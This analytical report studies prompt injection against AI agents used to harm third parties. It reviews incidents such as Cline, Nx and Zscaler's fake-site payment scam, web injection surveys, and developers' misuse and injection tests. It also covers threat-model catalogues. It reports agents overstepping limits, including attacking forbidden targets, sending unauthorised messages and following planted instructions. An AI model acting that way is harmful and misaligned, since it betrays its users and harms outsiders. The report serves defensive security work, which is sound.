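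The attack could have done much more damage. Whoever held the token could have added real malware, and the flaw had also exposed the credentials for Cline's editor extensions, which had been installed more than five million times. Cline replaced those credentials in time. The weakness was not unique to Cline. Khan notes that Aikido Security had already publicly described the same kind of misconfiguration, and Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, demonstrated a similar entry point in the project behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

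### Nx and Amazon Q

People discussing hijacked agents often mention two incidents from 2025 alongside Cline. Both involved AI coding tools and real software releases, but neither was agent hijacking.

In July 2025 someone slipped instructions into an official release of the Amazon Q extension, a coding assistant with nearly a million installations, telling it to delete its users' files and cloud resources. The instructions were in the product itself rather than in a web page or email the assistant read, and the intended victims were its own users. Amazon said that an error in the added code kept it from running and that no customer resources were affected, so there is no sign that outsiders were hurt.

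A similar, more recent case began on 29 October 2026, when a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. At most 5,000 users were affected, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, describes the added code as a conventional backdoor that tried to give the attacker remote access. It would have worked much the same way in an extension unrelated to AI.

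The Nx attack in August 2025 did much more damage. Nx is a widely used tool for building software, and attackers published versions of it containing malware that collected passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets from developers' machines. The malware also started any AI command-line tools it found there, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and asked them to look for sensitive files. It gave the tools these orders directly, as their user would, rather than through planted content.

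The Nx attack harmed third parties. The attackers later used stolen GitHub credentials to make private projects public, which exposed the code of organisations whose employees had installed Nx. But the AI tools only helped with the search, and the malware also collected credentials without them. The case is good evidence that criminals will use an AI tool they find on a victim's computer, but it provides little evidence about whether they can take one over from outside.

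Attackers got into both Nx and Cline through an automated process that handled text typed by strangers on GitHub. At Nx, ordinary software ran part of that text as a command, without a language model. At Cline, a model read the text and followed it. As in David C's comparison with SQL injection, the Nx developers could repair their flaw, while Cline had no equivalent repair for the model and removed the agent.

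### Planted text on the open web

Incidents become public by accident, so it helps to search for planted text systematically. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest search so far. It covered about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which amounted to 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The researchers looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as variations on telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. Two reviewers then sorted the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed injections. They discarded more than half of the matches, which is a reason to distrust any count based on keywords alone.

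Khodayari and colleagues were left with 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. They also searched two catalogues of internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. The additional ones came from targeted searches, so they help to describe the injections but not to estimate how common they are.

Most of the planted text was not there to take over anyone's agent for profit. Site operators themselves had put up about 80% of the Common Crawl examples, often to keep AI crawlers away from their content or make them produce rubbish. The researchers sorted all 15,387 injections by aim, with some counted under more than one heading:

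| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

None of these headings covers using a hijacked agent to attack a third party. The closest examples are probably 48 injections meant to make AI recruiting systems favour a particular job candidate, which would harm the other applicants if they worked. Another 157 contained destructive commands, but these would damage the system the agent was running on.

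Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the planted text worked. They took 100 examples and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate reached 8% for small models given plain text, which removes the clues that a passage was hidden from human readers. The commercial models' rate was 0.6% across all formats. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

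Even the successful attacks were barely hijacks, because the models had no tools and the worst outcome was a spoiled summary. The test also used text that people had already put on the web, much of it crude and years behind the best attacks. The low success rate is useful for judging today's web pages, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who has studied a particular agent and written text for it, as Khan did.

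The researchers describe their count as a lower limit. They could find only explicit text that matched their phrases, so they would have missed injections in images, most injections in other languages, and any that a site shows only to AI agents. They also had no access to pages behind a login. This is perhaps the biggest gap for harm to third parties, because nobody can survey private mailboxes, shared documents and company chats in this way, and those are where an agent can write to its user's colleagues and customers.

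The numbers may also have risen since. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Such injections are still rare even after that increase, and more planted text shows only that more people are trying to hijack agents, not that more of them succeed.

### Criminal attempts in 2026

Some attempts from 2026 were clearly criminal. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. In one, attackers built a fake documentation site for a programming library and pushed it up the search results. They used hidden text to tell coding agents that they needed to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment to their own cryptocurrency wallet. The site could also fool a human developer. In the other campaign, attackers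 imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the fake site as the real one.

Zscaler tested both sites on its own agent in a sandbox, using 26 models. Four models made the payment. Two models rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but none did when they could see the genuine site. The $3 price may have been chosen so that an agent with a small spending allowance would pay without asking for approval. But Mascellino reports no payment by an agent outside Zscaler's tests. And any money lost would have been the agent user's, so this is fraud through a hijacked agent but not against a third party.

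The closest thing to a caught hijack came in October 2026, when the security company Forever Security found a file of instructions for AI agents, disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines, in a customer's Downloads folder. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, the file was meant to make Codex change its settings and install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the package before it was installed, which suggests that Codex had begun to follow the instructions, though the report does not state this directly. When the researchers repeated the attack in isolation, Codex ran the attacker's program more than 90% of the time.

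That figure is far higher than the 1.6% in the web survey. The file was written for one particular agent, which is designed to trust files of that type because developers use them to give it standing instructions. The comparison suggests that the average injection on the web is ineffective but that a well-targeted one can be very effective. The intended victim was again the user.

A Russia-aligned group planted a prompt about nuclear weapons in its malware to disrupt AI tools that analyse malicious code, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026). This was a real-world prompt injection, but the group meant to disrupt the tools, not use them to attack anyone.

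There are signs that more attacks are coming. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents. A month earlier, *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reported that the security company ESET had seen a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets, which attackers place in open-source repositories. These reports are decent evidence that criminals intend to carry out such attacks, but not that they have succeeded.

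Headlines can make the situation look worse than it is. Researchers found 120 domains whose documentation for AI agents referred to names that nobody had claimed, and warned that criminals could exploit them. This is a serious weakness, but it isn't evidence that criminals have exploited it. TechRadar's headline for the story, *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, sounds like a wave of hijacks inside companies.

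### Why there may be more cases than we know of

Confirmed cases could be scarce partly because these attacks are hard to recognise. In the phishing example, if a colleague complains about the project manager's email, the IT department will probably assume a stolen password, reset it and close the case, because nobody has a reason to check what the assistant read that morning.

Public records can omit an agent's role in an attack even when investigators know about it. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the entry for the Cline release in a public vulnerability database, rates the severity as low and attributes the release to a compromised token. It leaves the type of weakness blank and does not mention the agent that sorted the issues. The record has fields for the affected package, version numbers and severity, but none for whether someone hijacked an agent or whom the agent was used to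 harm. Anyone who counted hijacks or built an incident database from such records would miss the best-documented case.

The Cline case also came to light through a good deal of luck. The project was public, an archive had kept a copy of the deleted issue, and Khan was watching the build records because Cline had not answered him. Cline's own checks did not find the problem. On 11 February the company told Khan that it had audited every release since December, found none unauthorised, and revoked all the exposed credentials. It was right about the releases, but the stolen token still worked, and the attacker used it six days later. An ordinary company whose agent reads private email has no public archive and no outside researcher checking its records.

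### The case that few reports mean few attacks

The other reading is that attackers mostly haven't tried. Security companies have a strong commercial interest in being first to announce such an attack, and they are clearly looking, but they have found only a $3 payment scam and a single file in one customer's Downloads folder. If hijacked agents were spamming or defrauding strangers in large numbers, someone would probably have found that too.

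Attackers also have easier options than hijacking someone else's agent. In September 2026, a criminal used a team of AI agents to steal thousands of third-party credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). The agents were the criminal's own, so they followed instructions and no other user could notice and switch them off. Someone who can run agents like that has little need for a stranger's, except for its access and reputation. Even at Cline, the attacker seems to have wanted the agent only to get an ordinary token, which they then used in an ordinary attack.

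This argument is strong for large campaigns. Thousands of hijacked assistants sending spam would produce many similar messages, which mail providers are good at spotting. The victim of a traffic flood would notice it at once, and investigators could trace some of the machines involved. Attacks of this size are unlikely to have gone on for long without a confirmed report.

The lack of reports is much weaker evidence about small, targeted attacks. One well-written email from the right account can be worth more to a criminal than a million pieces of spam, and a mail provider would have no pattern to match. The attack would also look exactly like a stolen password, which companies deal with all the time. We can therefore infer little from the lack of reports about how often this happens. Possible undercounting doesn't show that such attacks are common either, because we would also expect no reports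 if there were none. The simplest way to find out would be for investigators to check the agent's logs whenever an account with an agent attached sends something that its owner did not write.

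## What do misuse tests and security tests cover, and what falls between them?

Because there are so few confirmed incidents, most of the public evidence about hijacked agents comes from tests that developers run before they release a model. They publish the results in a system card, a long report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both run misuse tests, which check whether an agent will help a malicious user, and security tests, which check whether planted text can redirect an agent that is working for an innocent user. Misuse tests are mostly about harm to other people, while the harms that the companies list for security tests fall mainly on the user. Planted text that makes an agent attack a third party, as in the phishing example, belongs to both subjects, but neither company's prompt injection results show how often it works.

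### How the system cards divide the subject

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, has a two-part chapter on agent safety. (Fable is the public version of the model, and Mythos is the same model with fewer safeguards, for vetted organisations.) Section 5.1 covers malicious use, where the user wants something harmful and the model should refuse. Section 5.2 covers prompt injection, where the model should ignore the planted instruction and continue the user's task.

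Anthropic has kept this arrangement for several releases. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has the same two parts. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists them under the same numbers in the card that followed in November.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, spreads the material over more chapters. It puts malicious requests to agents under "model safety" and prompt injection under "robustness", next to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusal training. A separate chapter on alignment covers harm that an agent does without being asked. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, has the same headings. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) moved the assessment of catastrophic risks and the safeguards towards the front. Mowshowitz's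 *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists robustness to jailbreaks among those safeguards.

Grouping prompt injection with jailbreaks makes sense because both use hostile text to get a model to do something it shouldn't, and OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red in its tests of both. But this grouping sorts attacks by what they do to the model and leaves out who gets hurt afterwards. OpenAI's terms can also mislead a reader looking for outside victims. It describes an indirect prompt injection, which could harm anyone, as malicious instructions in "third-party content", where the third party is whoever supplied the text.

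Chapter headings are weak evidence about how a company works, since the people who write the two parts may work closely together. The headings matter here because the results are divided the same way. Each part has its own test cases, definition of correct behaviour and score, so a kind of harm that fits neither part well can easily go unscored.

### When the user asks for harm

In one of its misuse tests, Anthropic gives Claude Code, its coding agent, 61 requests that break the company's usage policy, such as requests to create malware, write code to flood a website with traffic, or build software to monitor someone without their consent. Testers ran each request ten times, and Mythos 5.1 refused in 90.3% of the 610 runs, leaving about 59 in which it did not.

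Another 61 requests in the same test are sensitive but allowed. They include running tools that map a network, checking websites for vulnerabilities and analysing the results of an authorised break-in test. The model should help with these, and it did 98.4% of the time. Without these requests, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

The other misuse test gives the model control of a sandboxed computer and 112 harmful tasks. The tasks cover surveillance and unauthorised data collection, creating and distributing harmful content, and large-scale abuse. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of them, equivalent to 96 tasks. Most of the tasks would hurt people other than the user, so developers do test for harm to third parties.

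Both tests ran without some of the released product's safeguards, so they measure the model's own judgement. Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the malicious coding requests, the lowest rate among the four Claude models compared, but 93.75% of the harmful computer tasks, the highest rate. The test sets are small and Anthropic does not give margins of error, so the exact ranking may not mean much. Still, the ten-point difference between the two tests is a reason to doubt that a single refusal rate describes how the model treats outsiders in general.

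A third test goes further and simulates the outsiders. The model gets tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking results on several invented social media platforms, which sometimes ban accounts or limit how often they can post. It has to run a campaign lasting several weeks, either to discourage people from voting for a candidate or to inflame divisions within a country. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had less training to refuse, to find out what the model could do for a determined attacker. The helpful-only Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the hardest versions of the two scenarios, but the fully trained model refused to take part.

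Claude simulates the targets in this test, and Anthropic warns that success with them may not carry over to people. The test is useful here mainly as proof that a developer can simulate a public and score an agent's campaign against it. Anthropic already does this for cases in which the user is the attacker.

OpenAI's misuse tests for agents use difficult examples drawn from real use, including conversations in which ChatGPT can act through connected services. OpenAI grades the agent's actions as well as its final reply, because an agent can send a harmful message and then write a polite summary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests, such as those for help planning violent attacks or committing fraud, more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

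Academic researchers have built similar tests. The best known is probably *AgentHarm*, which Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues published in 2024. It has 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and gives the agent simulated tools. The researchers scored both whether an agent refused and how much of the task it completed if it didn't. They found that some leading models of the time complied with many of the requests without a jailbreak. The results are old, but the design still illustrates misuse testing well, because a malicious person gives the orders and the victim is usually somebody else.

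### When planted text asks for harm

In the other half of its chapter, Anthropic measures how often an attacker can get the model to follow an injected instruction. Its example is an email whose hidden text tells the agent to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. Anthropic notes that an attacker could send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. It describes its safeguards as a way to "further protect users against prompt injection".

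Anthropic runs these tests on agents that write code, use software tools, operate a computer screen or browse the web. Part of the evidence comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan developed with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. Gray Swan organises public competitions in attacking AI models. The benchmark for Fable 5.1 used 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen from competition entries because they worked well against many models. The planted text is meant to make the agent steal private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make an unintended payment.

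OpenAI used a very similar set of 1,810 attacks for GPT-6 Astra and lists the same four kinds of harm. In the simplest version of each, the victim is the user or the user's employer, who loses files, money or control of a machine. The list doesn't include phishing the user's colleagues, spamming strangers or attacking somebody else's website.

These are short descriptions of large test sets, so some scenarios may well involve third parties, such as a customer whose system might be compromised. But both companies give results by the number of attempts an attacker makes, and Anthropic also separates coding from tool use and computer use, so readers can't work out a separate rate for scenarios involving third parties from either company's results.

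Combining the two halves of Anthropic's chapter wouldn't produce that rate either, because they test different systems. The misuse scores are for the model without the extra safeguards used in production. The injection scores are for the public version, which sometimes passes a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a filter detects possible misuse. In two coding tests with an automated attacker, every successful hijack of Fable 5.1 came through such a fallback. This suggests that a safeguard against malicious users can make an agent easier for an outsider to hijack, though the fallback may not have caused the hijacks, since the requests that triggered the filter may have been more dangerous to begin with. Neither a pure misuse test nor a test of the main model alone would reveal this kind of effect.

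### When nobody asks for harm

Agents can also do damage with no attacker present. OpenAI tests for this in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, project management and sales software. The instructions are ambiguous and the permissions are complicated, but every task can be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol produced what OpenAI counts as a misaligned outcome in 18.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.4%.

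OpenAI breaks that total down by type of harm. The rate of "unauthorized external communication" fell from 12.9% with Sol to 1.7% with Astra, and to 1.4% when Astra also had a policy telling it when to ask the user for approval. This category is the closest to the phishing example in either company's results, although an unauthorised message may embarrass the user without affecting the recipient. It covers agents that contact outsiders by mistake. A rate for agents that do so because an attacker told them to would be at least as useful.

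OpenAI created another test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. It took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the benchmark used in that evaluation, and added a tempting target in the surrounding infrastructure that the agent had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that a zero in this test does not show that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere.

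Anthropic has something similar. Mowshowitz's list of headings from the Claude Fable 5.2 card includes one on the model's propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries. The unauthorised Cline release reached developers through such a registry. The heading comes under alignment, so the concern is presumably a model that does this on its own initiative, but people who install the package would be harmed in the same way if planted text had prompted the model to publish it.

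One of OpenAI's alignment tests shows that the boundaries are uncertain. An agent with a browsing task can reach a simulated message board, where it finds instructions to disclose private information, promise future favours or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI classes this as unintended communication between agents. It is also close to an indirect prompt injection as defined here, since an innocent user's agent reads text planted to redirect it. It differs in that the agent went looking for the board, which was not part of its task.

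*OS-Harm*, by Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues (2025), covers all three situations in one suite of 150 tasks for agents operating a virtual desktop computer. In some tasks the user is malicious, in others the user is innocent but planted text tries to redirect the agent, and in the rest the agent may do harm by mistake. This makes it much easier to compare the three under the same conditions. But *OS-Harm* groups its tasks by where the harm originates, so even this suite has no separate score for what happens to third parties.

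### Who asks and who is harmed

The tests fall into place once we separate the person or text that prompts the harm from the person who suffers it.

| Who asks for the harm? | The user is harmed | A third party is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious user | Hardly applies, because the user is the attacker | Anthropic's coding, computer and influence tests; OpenAI's agentic misuse tests; AgentHarm; OS-Harm's misuse tasks |
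| Planted text | The four harms listed for the Gray Swan benchmark; most of OpenAI's message board test; OS-Harm's injection tasks | CAISI's phishing task; possibly some cases within the Gray Swan benchmark and OS-Harm, with no separate score |
| Nobody | OpenAI's workplace tests for unauthorised payments and destructive actions; OS-Harm's mistakes | OpenAI's tests for unauthorised messages and attacks on forbidden targets; the package registry test for Claude Fable 5.2 |

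Placing a test in the table takes some judgement, because one action can hurt several people. A data leak from a company's mailbox could go in either column, for instance. Moving a few such cases would not change the overall pattern. Developers have detailed tests for malicious users who want to hurt others, and for planted text that makes an agent steal from its user. The clearest published test of planted text that makes an agent hurt others is one task that CAISI wrote in early 2025.

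Tests in the bottom right of the table have multiplied quickly, and at least one was a response to an actual break-in. The Cline case does not seem to have prompted tests of planted text in the same way, perhaps because the agent's role was inferred and the damage was slight. It would be unfortunate if developers waited for a worse incident before measuring the problem.

### The catastrophic-risk frameworks

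Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have frameworks for the most serious risks, which define levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. Hijacking could matter to these frameworks too, because a model that can break into well-protected systems can do so on an attacker's orders as well as its user's. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra's cyber ability as "Critical", meaning that, given suitable tools and access, it can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without step-by-step human direction.

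OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, uses both words in a heading about models in public use. A hijacked agent doesn't fit either term well. Someone is misusing it, but that person is not the user, and the model has no harmful aim of its own. This matters in practice because one of OpenAI's measures was to train Astra to be more cautious with users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, and the project manager in the phishing example would presumably never be flagged.

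On the more favourable reading, OpenAI's wording is meant to cover harmful actions whatever their cause. A safeguard that blocks an attack on somebody's server should work regardless of who ordered it, which would be a good reason not to list every cause separately. It would still be unclear whether anyone had tested the safeguards on hijacked agents.

Hijacked agents fit less easily into Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's findings under the policy for Claude Opus 5 cover chemical and biological weapons and the risks of autonomous AI. Cyber tests are in a separate chapter outside the policy, and the card for Fable 5.1 has the same layout. The policy's closest threat model, "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue goals and conceal what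 they are doing. A capable hijacked agent could meet all of those conditions, but it would be pursuing the attacker's goal. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the public model's cyber and biology safeguards as a guard against misuse.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also puts cyber attacks under misuse and has a separate category for misalignment. None of these descriptions lists a hijacked deployment as a separate route to cyber harm.

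### The case that one test is enough

There is a good argument that the gap between misuse tests and security tests matters little. A hijack requires the agent to treat a stranger's text as an order. An agent that reliably treats such text as information will ignore any instructions in it, whether they are to hand over the user's files or to email the user's colleagues. On this view, the attack success rate on any decent set of planted instructions covers every possible victim, and a special test for third parties would add work without adding information.

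Experiments by Ye and colleagues lend this some support. Hijacks were far more likely when the model's internal activity represented planted text as the user's own words. Fixing that confusion about where text comes from should help everyone. With this approach, developers also don't have to imagine every way of hurting a stranger.

To harm a third party, planted text may have to get past two obstacles. The agent must first mistake the text for a legitimate order, and then agree to an order that it would often refuse from its own user. Suppose an agent accepts planted text as legitimate in 5% of attempts, and refuses 90% of harmful requests even from people it trusts. If the two were independent, the attack would work in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%, of attempts. Harm to third parties would then be rarer than theft from the user, and existing security tests would overstate how often it occurs.

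This is probably right for some attacks. A web page that openly tells an agent to write malware and send it to strangers faces both obstacles. If an agent were never hijacked, whatever the kind of instruction, a separate test would find nothing. The best models are getting closer to that on some benchmarks. On Gray Swan's, a single attempt to hijack Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time.

### Where the argument fails

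The second obstacle disappears when the harmful action looks like ordinary work. In the phishing example, the agent has to email people a link to meeting notes, which an assistant should do when its user asks. The request is harmful only because of who made it and where the link goes, so training the agent to refuse malicious requests won't help much.

Anthropic's coding test includes 61 permitted requests, such as checking websites for vulnerabilities, and the model gets credit for helping. Helping would be wrong if the same request came from text hidden in a document and the website belonged to a stranger. A misuse test can't detect this mistake, because its requests always come from the user. A security test could, but only if its planted instructions included an attack on an outsider. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more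 readily than Opus 5. That finding comes from a different test, but it is a concern here because an attacker can also claim to have permission.

Anthropic's results also suggest that resistance varies with the kind of software an agent is using, whereas the lock comparison treats it as one property that an agent either has or lacks. Without extra safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5 resisted planted text better than Fable 5.1 in the browser test and worse in the computer-use test. Fallbacks to older models explain some of this, but probably not all of it. If the kind of software matters this much, the kind of harm may matter too.

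The "asymptomatic carriers" in the AgentWorm experiments are more direct evidence. Kimi-K2.5 resisted instructions to harm its own user's machine better than instructions to infect other agents, although both came from the same attacker by the same route. This was only one model and one kind of attack. The difference could easily go the other way with others, and that uncertainty is the best reason to measure it.

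Even if the rates were identical, the harm could differ. In Anthropic's example, one email goes to a thousand inboxes. If the attack works 0.1% of the time, it hijacks one agent on average. If the attacker uses that agent to get private messages, one user's mailbox is exposed. If the attacker instead has it send phishing emails to everyone on the user's calendar, and that is 30 people, each of them gets a convincing message from someone they know. Real rates may be higher or lower than the benchmark's, but each hijacked agent could still reach all 30 people, and the harm grows if any of them has an agent that follows the email's instructions in turn.

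Finally, the argument applies to a robust agent, and third parties can't choose which agent is used. The project manager can switch to a model that is harder to hijack, but the colleagues on the calendar can't make that choice for everyone who has their address. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the leading models from other developers that Anthropic compared with its own. A very low attack success rate for one model helps its users, but third parties can still be attacked through any weaker agent that can write to them.

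## Which threat model fits a hijacked agent?

A threat model briefly describes the attack that a test or safeguard is meant to address. Security engineers usually write one first, because a defence that stops one kind of attacker may do nothing against another. The model that best fits a hijacked agent harming a third party combines two existing ones. The attacker is an outsider who can only plant text, as in work on prompt injection, and the victim is someone other than the user, as in work on misuse. The main public catalogues of attacks have room for this combination, but they mostly leave readers to infer who the victim is.

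### What a threat model states

A useful threat model specifies the attacker, their initial access, their goal, the assets at stake and the victim. Leaving out the victim can change what a test measures. Suppose a tester wants to know whether planted text can make an agent send an email it shouldn't. The tester will check the email for private files if the victim is the user, but has to check it for a malicious link if the victim is the recipient. The phishing email about meeting notes would pass the first check and fail the second.

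People also use "threat model" more loosely. OpenAI lists six "threat models" that it used to test Auto-review, a second model that checks some of an agent's commands before they run. They include disclosing private data, taking destructive actions, and sending or publishing something the user didn't ask for. Most are kinds of harmful action and don't specify an attacker. That is fine for Auto-review, because it should block an unauthorised email whoever prompted it. But a tester can't use such a list to work out how hard an attacker will try to get past the reviewer, or where to look for damage afterwards.

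### The threat model written out

In Perplexity's response to the US government, Li and colleagues divide an agent's adversaries into five classes: people who control outside content, suppliers of components such as models and tools, attackers on the network, insiders, and people with access to the user's device. Someone who hijacks an agent to attack third parties normally belongs to the first class, though using a malicious add-on, as in the AgentWorm experiments, would make them a supplier of components.

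The misuse model is easiest to see in studies of real criminals. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a year of investigations at Anthropic into how attackers use AI in cyber operations, and maps the attacks onto ATT&CK, MITRE's database of the techniques that human attackers use. In these attacks, the AI is the attacker's own tool, with no innocent user in between.

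| | Misuse | Prompt injection, as usually tested | Hijacked agent used against a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | An outsider | An outsider |
| Starting access | Direct instructions to the agent | Text that the agent will read | Text that the agent will read |
| Goal | Harm other people with the model's help | Take the user's data or money, or control the user's machine | Deceive, attack or infect other people |
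| Asset the attacker uses | The model's skill | The agent's access | The agent's access, its user's reputation and the computing someone else pays for |
| Asset the attacker damages | Other people's | The user's or deployer's | Other people's |
| Victim | Usually a third party | The user or deployer | A third party |

The table has two rows for assets, where a simpler threat model would have one. In an ordinary theft, the attacker breaks into the system that holds what they want, so one row is enough. In the phishing example, however, the attacker uses the project manager's mailbox to get the colleagues' passwords. An engineer who lists only the company's own assets will include the mailbox but find nothing missing from it, and may well conclude that the attack did no damage.

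The threat model also needs to include how closely the user supervises the agent. Getting an agent to send a strange email is much harder if a person has to approve it first. The email worm Morris II depended heavily on the assumption that agents send mail without approval.

Deciding how much indirect harm to include is harder. The Cline case belongs here because the downloaders were third parties. But the hijack itself was apparently just a theft from the deployer, and existing injection tests cover such thefts in principle. A separate threat model therefore adds the most when the agent itself acts on outsiders, by writing to them, attacking their systems or passing them infected files.

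### OWASP's ten risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, lists, in order, agent goal hijack, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents.

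The phishing example would come under the first heading, and probably the second. Both describe what goes wrong inside the agent, so they apply whoever the victim is. Harm to outsiders is implied but has no heading of its own. The heading on human trust seems closest, but it is mainly about people who rely too much on an agent they are using. The colleagues in the phishing example trust the project manager and may not know an agent is involved.

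OWASP's arrangement suits developers, who need a list of things to fix, and fixing goal hijacking protects everyone. But a team could work through all ten headings without writing down who the agent can email.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems that is modelled on ATT&CK. Its command-and-control entry, *AI Agent*, closely matches what Rehberger and HiddenLayer demonstrated. An attacker uses planted text to change an agent's behaviour, has it fetch and carry out commands, and keeps control by altering its configuration or memory. The attacker may also tell the agent not to report its actions to the user. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces ATLAS entries, lists the technique's maturity as "demonstrated", which fits the lack of confirmed criminal cases.

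The victim in this entry is whoever owns the system the agent runs on. A related MITRE entry, *Local AI Agent*, has the same focus. It warns that an attacker who controls an agent effectively gains all of its access, possibly including complete control of the machine. Someone outside that machine could easily be harmed as a result, but the entry is about how the attacker compromises the machine. ATLAS also addresses the defender elsewhere, defining the discovery stage of an attack as an adversary trying to figure out "your AI environment".

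However, ATLAS's External Harms entry does cover attackers who use a victim's system to harm outsiders, including the general public. An analyst could record the phishing example by combining that entry with the one for prompt injection. ATLAS therefore accommodates the example better than the other catalogues considered here, but the analyst has to know to combine the two entries. Someone who starts from the command-and-control entry could miss the example, because it involves no command channel.

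### Promptware

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), by Nassi (who also worked on Morris II), Schneier and colleagues, treats prompt injection as the first step of a longer attack that resembles malware. A kill chain is a list of the stages of an attack, which defenders use to find places to interrupt it. The stages of promptware include getting in through a prompt injection, overriding the model's safety training, making the infection persist, spreading to other systems or users, and carrying out the attacker's objective.

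This model explicitly covers attacks on other people, because its spreading stage includes attacks that pass from one user's assistant to another's. Morris II fits that stage very well. The model is less definite about third parties who don't run an agent. Phishing a colleague would come under the final stage, which covers almost anything the attacker wants, from theft to fraud.

The phishing example also shows that the kill chain is a better guide to long campaigns than to an attack that uses one planted email. The attack goes almost straight from the first stage to the last, with no need to persist or spread, so a company that relied on catching attackers in the middle stages would miss it.

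### CAISI's request for information

In January 2026 CAISI asked companies and researchers how to measure and improve the security of AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) divides the new risks into attacks that use hostile data (such as indirect prompt injection), models with deliberate backdoors, and uncompromised models that still threaten security, for instance by pursuing the wrong objective. It covers agents that can make lasting changes outside their own system, which includes any agent that can send an email.

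The request then excludes "feedback on the misuse of AI agent systems to carry out cyberattacks", unless the information bears directly on the security of agents. When a hijacked agent attacks a stranger's server, the case involves both an injection, which is in scope, and a cyberattack carried out with an agent, which may not be. The exception probably covers the attack, since the hijack is a failure of the agent's security, but a respondent could reasonably describe how the hijack happens and leave out the attack. The exclusion looks deliberate, because NIST has separate draft guidance on misuse. The developers' system cards separate misuse from security in much the same way.

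NIST's question 4(c), on the risks of interactions between agents and "counterparties", does mention outsiders. Its list of counterparties starts with people who aren't using the agent directly and also includes web services and other agents. This is a better place to raise hijacked agents' attacks on third parties than any of the OWASP headings. However, the question doesn't specify whether the agent endangers the counterparty or the reverse. NIST also left 4(c) out of the nine questions it selected for respondents with little time.

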